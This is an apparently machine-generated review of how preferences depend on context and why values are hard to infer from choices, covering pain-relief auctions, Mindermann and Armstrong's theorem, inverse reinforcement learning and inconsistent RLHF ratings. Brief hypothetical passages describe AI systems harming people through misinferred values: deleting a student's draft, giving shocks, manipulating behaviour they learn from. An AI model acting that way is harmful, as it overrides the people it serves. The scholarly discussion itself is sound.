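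If an adapting brain processes stable values, a single number should have little effect, because nerve cells adapt over many trials. The Bayesian version of this view predicts that a number will pull the price a person will pay towards it, provided that she takes it as a sign of what such things usually cost. The pull should be stronger when her sense of the value is noisy, and it should vanish when she knows the number came from a die. These predictions match the evidence from Amsterdam, and Lee and Morewedge's results, better than those of either of the other views. But a simple Bayesian would give equal weight to three equally informative numbers regardless of their order, and the students who priced three different sounds gave the most weight to the first number.

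## Whether values can be recovered from context-dependent choices

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI safety, asked how anyone could tell an AI system what people want when their choices depend on how the options are worded. He began with Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem. When they said that one programme would save 200 of 600 people, 72 per cent of participants chose it over a gamble. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

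Muehlhauser thought the problem started in the senses, which also work by comparison. Blue jeans look the same blue in a dim room and in sunlight, although far more light reaches the eye outdoors. Cells in the retina respond to differences from the average light around them, so the brain gets no information about the absolute amount. He argued that the brain can't directly value an intensity it has no information about. If a shock of exactly 140 volts would cure someone's illness, her brain couldn't value 140 volts as such, because her nerves don't carry information about voltage.

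One reader replied that people care about many things they never sense directly, such as whether they have $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank. Another reader thought vision was an odd example of a problem, since the eye discards the brightness of the day and keeps the colour of the jeans, which is usually what people want to know. Muehlhauser then softened his wording and said only that the finding limits our theories of what motivates people.

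The replies are right that losing absolute intensities doesn't stop anyone from valuing things in the world, but value is harder to check than colour. A physicist can measure the light that jeans reflect and confirm that we saw their colour correctly. We can judge what relief from a shock is worth only from what people say and do and what happens in their brains. When a bidder's price changes with the shocks she has just felt, we can't compare it with a true price to tell whether she is correcting an error or making one.

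### Four bids and several explanations

Suppose a volunteer makes these four bids to avoid the same medium shock. The figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Vlaev and colleagues found in the pain auction.

| Previous shock | Bid with 40p endowment | Bid with 80p endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20p | 40p |
| High | 12p | 24p |

If a program assumes that relief has one fixed value and that bids differ only by random error, it will average the bids and infer a value of 24 pence. If it instead assumes that she offers a constant share of her endowment, it will infer a share of one half after low pain and three tenths after high pain.

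If her endowment rises to £10, the first program still estimates the value of relief at 24 pence, while the second predicts bids of £5 and £3. If the programs were buying on her behalf and relief cost £1, only the second would buy it.

After 400 such bids, 100 in each of the four situations, the first program would still infer 24 pence, with a standard error of about half a penny. A careful statistician would reject the fixed value because the bids cluster at four amounts instead of scattering around 24 pence. But several rules fit all four amounts exactly, so she would still have to choose which one should replace it.

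In the original auction, the highest possible price doubled along with the endowment, so the volunteer might be offering a share of that price. Or she might be offering a share of her endowment, up to a limit such as 45 pence. An experimenter could tell these rules apart with two new tests. The table gives the predicted bid after low pain.

| Assumption | £10 endowment, prices up to £10 | 80p endowment, prices up to 40p |
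|---|---|---|
| Fixed value with random error | 24p | 24p |
| Share of the endowment | £5 | 40p |
| Share of the top price | £5 | 20p |
| Share of the endowment, up to 45p | 45p | 40p |

The experimenter could study the effect of earlier pain in the same way. She could vary the previous shock and the block's average separately, or ask how many seconds of icy water, rather than how much money, the volunteer would accept to avoid the shocks. If the number of seconds stayed the same after low and high pain but the bids in pence changed, the instability would probably come from how the volunteer uses money.

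Suppose the tests show that she offers a share of her endowment. The program can now predict her bids, but it still can't determine what relief is worth to her, because the same bids could have either of two causes. She may treat the £10 as a separate budget because she likes to manage her money that way, in which case a program acting for her should be willing to pay £5. Or she may not have thought about the rest of her money, in which case £5 is probably a mistake.

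### Why behaviour fixes only a combination

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never settle a question like this. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a decision rule, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Writing π for her behaviour, we have

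p(R) = π.

The proof is short:

1. Give the observer perfect knowledge of π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. More data can't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does.
2. Pick any reward function at all.
3. There is a decision rule that turns this reward function into exactly her behaviour. It is the rule that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless.
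4. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function.

Inferring a reward function from choices without knowing the decision rule is like trying to work out a rectangle's width when you know only that its area is 24. An observer who knew the decision rule could narrow down the reward function, just as you could find the width if you knew the height.

Most of the combinations that fit are absurd. Mindermann and Armstrong call three of them degenerate. The table shows each of these applied to the pain bidder.

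| Decision rule | Reward function | What it would mean for the bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Do whatever brings the most reward now | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants to bid exactly 20p after low pain with a 40p endowment, and so on. She has no interest in pain or money. |
| Do whatever brings the least reward now | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She hates making exactly those bids, and always does what she hates most. |
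| Do the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and makes her bids by rote. |

All three accounts predict every bid she will ever make, but they have different implications for how to help her. A helper who believed she was a perfect maximiser would think her life couldn't be improved, since she already does exactly what she wants. One who believed she was a perfect minimiser would try to stop her making her usual bids, and one who believed she wanted nothing would see no way to help her.

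A sensible account of her choices is that she dislikes pain, likes money and weighs the two with some bias from recent shocks. The opposite account is that she likes pain, dislikes money and chooses what she likes least, with the same bias. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same choices. But a machine that tried to satisfy the preferences in the second account would take her money and give her shocks.

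Hedging gives only limited protection. Suppose that giving relief is worth 1 to her if she dislikes pain and −1 if she likes it, and that withholding relief is worth the reverse. The wrong choice then leaves her 2 points worse off than the right choice. A machine that tosses a coin gets her 0 on average, which is 1 point worse than the right choice whether she likes or dislikes pain. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that this holds generally. If a machine knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

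### Why the simplest account may be wrong

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this principle doesn't rule out the explanation that a woman loves bidding exactly 20 pence, although it seems as though it should. They measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down.

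No account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour, because applying the account's decision rule to its reward function gives that behaviour. The degenerate accounts come close to this minimum, since each adds only a line or two of code, such as "reward her for doing this", to a description of her behaviour.

You might hope that a sensible account would win because it summarises the bids neatly. All four of the invented bids follow the formula

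bid = endowment × 3 / (2 + previous pain),

where the previous pain is 4 for a low shock and 8 for a high one. An observer could read the 3 as the value of relief and the rest as the bias in her decision rule. But someone who thinks she wants nothing can use the same formula as a short description of what she does by rote, and say that the 3 is only a number. Whatever shortens the sensible account also shortens its rivals.

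The sensible account needs extra information to separate her values from her biases. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an account's probability before anyone looks at the data. An account that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less likely.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex. They point out that a full account of anchoring would have to give the exact size of the effect in each case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The social security experiment found the opposite, with the digits moving bids for wine more than bids for chocolates, though with so few students the difference could be chance. Still, any real difference between products would need its own explanation.

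Their better argument is that people disagree about what is rational. In one set of studies, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another, by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So what counts as a "sensible" account of the pain bidder depends partly on who is judging her, and her bids don't contain that information.

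Even if the conjecture is wrong, Occam's razor can still barely distinguish an account from its opposite, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. Program length depends on the programming language, so we could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short, but we would first have to know which account was sensible.

The longer version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper considers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference, because the rule that ignores reward runs about as fast as the behaviour it produces. Requiring the decision rule and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate accounts, but probably not mixtures of them, such as an account in which a woman acts by rote on weekdays and loves whatever she does at weekends.

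### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that everyone has a reward function, so it can't be evidence that people lack values and only compare options. To someone who already holds that view, the account in which a person wants nothing may not seem so absurd. Srivastava and Schrater's model, which records what people chose but not what they enjoyed, is fairly close to that account.

The problem also arises when choices don't depend on context. Someone who always bids 30 pence for relief from pain might love pain and always choose badly, and her bids couldn't rule this out. But the obvious default is to assume that she knows what she wants and that relief is worth 30 pence to her. The volunteer who bids 20, 12, 40 and 24 pence has no single price, so any estimate of what relief is worth to that volunteer depends much more on the observer's assumptions.

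An observer who follows Stigler and Becker can still say that she maximises her reward perfectly, if he lets the reward depend on what she has just felt, so that relief really is worth more to her after low pain. An observer who thinks the brain adapts will instead attribute the difference to her decision rule. If he works backwards from the bids using the formula above, all four give the same value of 3. If he replaces the 2 in the formula with 10, the bids after low pain give a value of 7 and those after high pain give 5.4. He can use the bids to choose 2 over 10, but only because he has assumed that the value is the same in both situations.

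The two observers would treat her differently. Suppose a nurse has one dose of a painkiller and can give it during a medium pain that follows a low one or during a medium pain that follows a high one. The dose does more good after the low pain if the first observer is right, but equal good at either time if the second is right.

The theorem also concerns behaviour alone, and we might learn more by looking at how people reach their decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong's longer version gives an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. In this hand, the two aims are opposites but lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether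 she called because she expected to win or to lose.

To do that, we would have to know which part of the procedure represented her chance of winning. A variable's name may indicate this in a computer program, but brains have no such labels. Neuroscientists can record from the same cells for decades and still disagree about what they represent, as they do about value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. Brain recordings could rule out some decision rules, but someone would still have to interpret the recordings.

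A system that acts on people as well as observing them can also change the behaviour it learns from. Someone selling relief could give the volunteer a mild shock before each auction, raise her bids from 12 pence to 20, and conclude that she values relief more than he had thought. Mindermann and Armstrong give a similar example, in which manipulative adverts lead people to buy something and a naive system concludes that they must like it. The volunteer's bids are consistent with a reward function under which the seller served her preferences, and also with one under which he overrode them.

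Yet people judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, and they call these normative assumptions. For example, most of us assume that a person who cries out dislikes what is happening to her. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let us work out the rest.

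### When the observer knows the bias

Assuming that someone has a specific bias can reverse the obvious interpretation of her choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) studied imaginary diners who may give in to temptation. These diners use what economists call hyperbolic discounting: they divide the value of a future reward by 1 plus a constant times the delay. If the constant is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to them today, so they would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so they prefer to wait the extra day for the larger sum.

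One diner sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Another diner takes a long detour to the café, apparently to avoid passing the shop. An observer who assumes only random error has to treat both routes as mistakes. Evans and colleagues' program computes how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of temptation are, given the route.

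They then gave the program data on three meals, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A program with no model of temptation inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because her detour on the way there suggested she had been trying to resist the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three meals, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café.

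This demonstrates well that counting choices can mislead, but the evidence that people reason in the same way is weak. Fifty-four per cent of 50 people is 27 against 23, close to an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who already knew that the diner liked the café did give the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation.

The human judges did not know the truth either, since the diner was imaginary, so their agreement with the program shows only that both made similar assumptions. Evans and colleagues accept this limitation and call for other ways to test such programs.

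A route often had more than one explanation. When the map showed a closed noodle shop near the café, the detour could also mean that the diner had wanted noodles and hadn't known the shop was closed. A program that allows for false beliefs as well as temptation will therefore rightly draw less certain conclusions from the same data.

Biased behaviour can even reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, if the observer understands the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of someone who could collect one of two rewards, each close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person ignores the danger and heads for her preferred reward.

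Something similar could happen in the pain auction. Suppose relief from a medium shock is worth 50 pence to a volunteer and relief from a high one is worth 90 pence, but she can't bid more than her endowment of 40 pence. If she is rational, she bids 40 pence for both. If she habitually bids only three tenths of what something is worth to her, she bids 15 pence and 27 pence, and an observer who knows this can recover both values. An observer who doesn't will underestimate how much she minds the shocks.

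### Learning the bias from data

In practice nobody knows a person's biases exactly, so researchers have tried to learn them along with the reward function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the chance of slipping off course. Each type also had a version that sometimes chose at random, with better moves more likely.

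The learning programs needed two kinds of assumption to infer rewards. All of them assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. That alone can't distinguish someone who seeks what she likes from someone who consistently seeks what she hates. So one program also learned how the person plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another had no known rewards but started from a model of perfect planning and adjusted it to fit the person's choices.

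Shah and colleagues scored each program by giving its inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring how much real reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the average for all 12 kinds of simulated person, and then two results for a person who planned well apart from random errors.

| What the program assumed | Reward, all kinds of person | Reward, person with random errors | Moves correctly predicted, same person |
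|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0% | 8.5% | 56.7% |
| Planning with random errors | 79.7% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Some known rewards | 89.5% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| A start from perfect planning | 86.4% | 91.3% | 60.8% |
| No such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 67.1% |

The program in the last row learned the planning and the rewards together, without any constraint favoring a sensible answer. It was the best at predicting what the person would do on a new grid, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This is what we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, and it suggests that how well a model predicts choices is not a reliable measure of how well it has learned human values.

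Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network used for learning planned imprecisely, and the resulting loss was larger than the gain from learning. For people who planned perfectly, a program with an exact model of their planning achieved 98.1 per cent, while the programs that learned achieved between 86 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning has to be combined with what psychologists already know about human biases. These were simulations with early networks, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

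Rewards of known value are a promising way to study real bidders, because experimenters can create them. Cason and Plott, for example, used a card worth exactly $2. A program could compare each person's offers with $2, learn how she misuses the auction, and correct her bids for pain relief. But the misunderstanding in that task didn't carry over to the close variants that Bull, Courty and colleagues tried, so the program's designers shouldn't assume that it carries over from cards to shocks.

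### When the assumption is wrong

Shah and colleagues give an example of how badly a program can misjudge what someone values when it assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. A program that assumes temptation explains all her behavior might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

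Small errors in a model of someone's behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred rewards. In the Bradley-Terry model, if someone chooses relief over money 99 per cent of the time, the rewards of the two options differ by 4.6. The difference is 6.9 at 99.9 per cent and 9.2 at 99.99 per cent. An error of less than one percentage point can therefore double the inferred difference, which grows without limit as the percentage approaches 100.

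Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in 2022 that a small error in the assumed decision rule can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the error in the rule. The formula for the four bids is an example of this milder case. If an observer uses 3 where the true rule has 2, he infers values of 3.5 after low pain and 3.3 after high pain, which still nearly agree. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far a person can depart from each of the standard decision rules before a program draws false conclusions about her rewards by assuming she follows it.

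These results concern errors in the rule that the observer has written down, but the observer can also leave something out of it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model omits. For example, the pain auction limited bids, so a program could mistake a bid at the limit for the full value that the bidder placed on relief.

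A person's beliefs about the agent she is judging can also end up in the learned reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one beside a cliff and a longer one inland. If she thinks the car drives perfectly, she will prefer the short route, and if she thinks it drives badly, the long one. Her wish for a quick and safe journey is the same in both cases. A program that ignored her beliefs could wrongly infer that she values speed differently when only her opinion of the car has changed. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about what a system could do and found that their preferences changed too.

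### Recent work on what an observer can identify

Recent theoretical work has described more exactly what remains uncertain even when the observer knows the decision rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for people who choose as well as they can apart from a known kind of random variation. Their behaviour can't distinguish a reward r from

r + Φ(present situation) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation),

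where Φ is any function that gives each situation a number and β is how much a reward one step later counts. Suppose β is 1 and Φ is −5 for sitting in the laboratory chair and 0 for everything else. A volunteer then gains 5 points when she sits down to bid and loses them when she gets up. Since this happens whatever she bids, her bids can't reveal whether the 5 points are there.

The extra points are harmless here, but they could matter if a machine used the inferred reward somewhere else. If she no longer lost the 5 points when she got out of the chair, the machine might try to seat her as often as possible. Observing people in varied settings can prevent such mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to a new setting, even if the observer can't fully identify it, if the effects of people's actions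 differed enough across the observed settings.

People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier programs allowed for mistakes but generally assumed that a person's behaviour stays the same. They study how to infer a reward function from someone whose behaviour changes as she learns. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis describes such a person. If an observer gave her first and fiftieth bids equal weight, the resulting estimate would mix her early confusion with her considered view.

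*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated language models' preferences together with the flaws in their decision-making. The models played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. The method allowed for limited planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional choices made without regard to the outcome.

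A description of a language model fitted to its choices in one game helped predict its choices in the other games, but preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently do so. As in preference reversals between choosing a bet and pricing it, the form of the question affected the answer.

Abels and colleagues instructed language models to follow 24 different preference profiles, so they could also compare the inferred preferences with the instructed ones, a check that isn't available with people. The two mostly agreed. This is more reassuring than good prediction alone, since even Shah and colleagues' worst program predicted well. However, a language model may not fully adopt the preferences its instructions describe.

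An observer can also change the situation on purpose. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, imagine a user who repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the results. The observer can't see the results, and the user may misperceive them. Suppose she visits a café that is good 80 per cent of the time, but notices only three quarters of the good visits and remembers the rest as bad. She will believe it is good 60 per cent of the time, and will go there exactly as often as an accurate person whose café is good 60 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that no observer can distinguish two such users by their choices. In their simulations, standard classification programs identified the user correctly half the time, no better than guessing.

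They had more success with confirmation bias, where a user discounts bad results when she expects good ones. If an observer repeatedly makes an option fail, an accurate user will give up on it, while a biased one will keep returning. In simulations, the observer could distinguish the two with high reliability after 16 failures in a row if he could force the user to keep choosing the option, and within 27 rounds if he had to wait for her to choose it. But this test can't identify the café visitor, because she sees bad visits correctly and would stop going, as an accurate person would.

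Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and that nobody should fabricate results. They tested only simulated users and some language models. The pain auction allows gentler interventions that a volunteer could agree to in advance, such as a £10 endowment or a lower top price.

Interventions don't get around Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, because it already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation, including any that an experimenter might create. Biechy and colleagues' observer can identify the biased user because he assumes there are only two types of user, and they say their guarantees hold only within the types they assume. Similarly, an experimenter who offers the pain bidder £10 can find out which of several decision rules she follows. But if she bids £5, he still has to decide whether relief is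 worth £5 to her or the bid is a mistake that a machine acting for her should correct.

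## Unstable ratings in the data that train language models

The people who supply preferences to AI developers usually compare or score written answers, whereas people in pain experiments bid for relief from electric shocks. The ratings could be much steadier than the bids. They could also be less steady, because a rater who knows that a shock hurts may never have considered whether one polite answer is better than another.

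### One reward function per person

In standard RLHF, developers fit a single reward function to everyone's choices. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when people differ. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, and 30 per cent prefer answer B by 10 units. On average, B is better by 2.3 units. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the users who prefer A pick it 73 per cent of the time, and the others almost never pick it. A therefore wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

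Aouad and colleagues propose a method that ranks answers by their average utility, provided that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around that average. Their model still gives each user one fixed utility function plus random noise. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, accept that a person's preferences can shift as she gains experience or meets new situations. Their system infers a new person's reward function from a few of her choices and how long each one took, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. But their mathematical model gives each type of person one fixed reward function.

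Pooling data from a single person can cause a program to make the same error if she slightly prefers A on most days and strongly prefers B on the rest.

### Looking for raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have spent years improving how they combine ratings without first checking that the ratings are preferences. They searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice.

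For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. Each person scored up to four answers to their opening message on sliders from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest score then gave two answers to each later message. The computer recorded every score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

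The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains scores from 100 people, who each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to estimate how close sentences were in meaning, and counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points.

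| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Typical rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The figures in the PRISM column are hard to reconcile. If 547 of the 683 pairs were less than 15 points apart and the average difference was 23.7, the other 136 must have differed by almost 60 points on average. Yet the 44 of them that the researchers examined most closely differed by only 35. The paper also reports a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold and included 43,933 pairs, of which 55 per cent were inconsistent. The last two rows of the table would fit this larger set much better.

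The larger set may include pairs of different answers to the same message. Four answers make six pairs, so the opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations alone could supply about 48,000 pairs. People should score a good answer and a bad one differently, so the 56 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often raters contradict themselves. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical answers.

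All 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of requests. In four of those pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have produced some of the 240 differences.

### Four kinds of response

Of the 65 pairs with identical answers, 44 also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories. The first is the non-attitude, an idea they took from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. The second is constructed preference, in Slovic's sense.

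| Category | How to recognise it | Example, with the two scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | A large swing on content that gives no basis for a preference | A correct answer about the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt (89 and 15) | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the rater judges by whatever stands out | Several reasonable criteria that conflict | A neutral answer on whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model (87 and 54) | 14 |
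| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the answer or the scale | A high or middling score for an obvious failure | An answer that only repeated the user's message (47 and 1) | 4 |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view that hasn't settled | Moderate scores on a question of values | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person (63 and 85) | 1 |

In the most striking case, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

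These 44 pairs can't show how common each category is, because the researchers picked only pairs at least 15 points apart, which excluded almost all steady preferences. If raters had scored 1,000 answers twice and contradicted themselves only on these 44, non-attitudes would make up 2.5 per cent of the total instead of 57 per cent.

The categories also depend heavily on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues, who considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference. They classed all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but the result is partly due to their using content to assign the categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently,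 and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

Some of the pairs may not be ratings made at different times. One rater gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which answered a thank-you message and mentioned tips on investing money. A model is unlikely to write that sentence in two separate conversations, but it could easily have written it twice in one turn, when PRISM showed two answers from the same model. The rater might then have scored one and ignored the duplicate. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Ignored duplicates wouldn't explain scores of 89 and 15, but they could explain some of the oddest cases without any change of mind.

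Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating an item after a gap to expose non-attitudes, and rewording it to expose constructed preferences. Neither test detects raters who interpret the question differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be consistent while answering a different question. Researchers would have to interview the raters or compare their answers across many items to find this out.

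### The same request in different words

Seven pairs of nearly identical requests in PluriHarms provided a rough test of whether wording affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
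| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three, 16.7 per cent of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

The test lacks a baseline, because nobody scored exactly the same request twice. If wording had no effect but each score contained random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 16 per cent of pairs would still differ by more than 30 points. For the bank and the app, the average score hardly changed between wordings, so random error could explain most of the differences within pairs.

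The 15-point drop for the reactor is better evidence that wording matters, since random errors should largely cancel out across 91 people. But one of the two requests mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which may sound more like an engineer's job. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a rater might reasonably have disagreed.

In the remaining four pairs, 7.9 per cent of the 392 comparisons went the wrong way by more than 15 points. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers also surveyed 15 new people, and two of them (about 13 per cent) gave equivalent wordings scores at least 15 points apart.

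### Whether filtering raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent raters affect the final judgement of what is harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her scores picked at random.

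A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole set. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, which suggests their scores had at least some structure.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency skews ratings towards leniency, so it won't average out like ordinary noise.

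But their ratio compares scores for different requests, and a careful rater should score different requests differently. Suppose a theme contains five dangerous requests. A strict rater gives all five 100, so her variance is zero. A more lenient rater gives them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, so her variance is 200. If both have an expected variance of 800, the ratios are 0 and 0.25. The lenient rater looks less consistent only because she distinguishes between requests that the strict rater scores at the top of the scale. This ceiling could produce part of the correlation even if each rater would repeat her own scores exactly.

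The paper's main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 out of 150, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure may count both comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent half flipped only 17 verdicts, or 11.3 per cent.

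Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline requests, aiming for 64 per cent of them to come from the middle of the range of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when a random half is removed, so it is hard to say how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

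Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a trained model. If lenient raters tend to look inconsistent, a developer who removes inconsistent raters will also make the model stricter, perhaps unintentionally. Developers also can't easily screen raters in advance, since age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

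### Noise or inattention

Developers could account for unreliable raters by, for example, extending the Bradley-Terry model to give each rater her own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but argue that the four categories need different remedies. A developer should discard a score that contains no preference, fix a confusing scale, and treat a constructed preference with caution. They also say that standard noise models can't easily handle errors that lean towards leniency.

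Their argument about remedies is the stronger one because it doesn't rely on the correlation that the ceiling may have inflated. They also accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it, which a developer can reasonably use. But 75 per cent can also come from someone who always picks A when it appears first and, having no preference otherwise, picks it half the time when it appears second.

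A simpler objection is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently. But they give no separate figures for those raters, and attention could also vary with content, since a rater may read a greeting less carefully than a question about politics. For a greeting scored 10, 50 and 100, inattention seems at least as likely an explanation as the lack of an attitude.

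Deliberately having raters judge some items twice would help to settle this at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first rating and the repeat. If 10,000 ratings cost 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

### The same raters two years later

There is better evidence that some of what PRISM's raters expressed was stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them in 2025 and showed them the short statements they had written in 2023 about how they wanted an AI system to behave. 92 per cent agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, although far more of the raters now used language models every day. But agreeing with your own words is easier than producing them again, and people in the experiment with switched photographs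 even defended choices they had never made.

Each person then talked to four language models without knowing which was which. They scored and ranked the models, and bid up to $10 for a week's subscription to each in a hypothetical random-price auction. Their scores and rankings agreed on the best model 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Their scores and bids agreed 72.3 per cent of the time. So many people's favourite changed with the form of the question, even within a few minutes.

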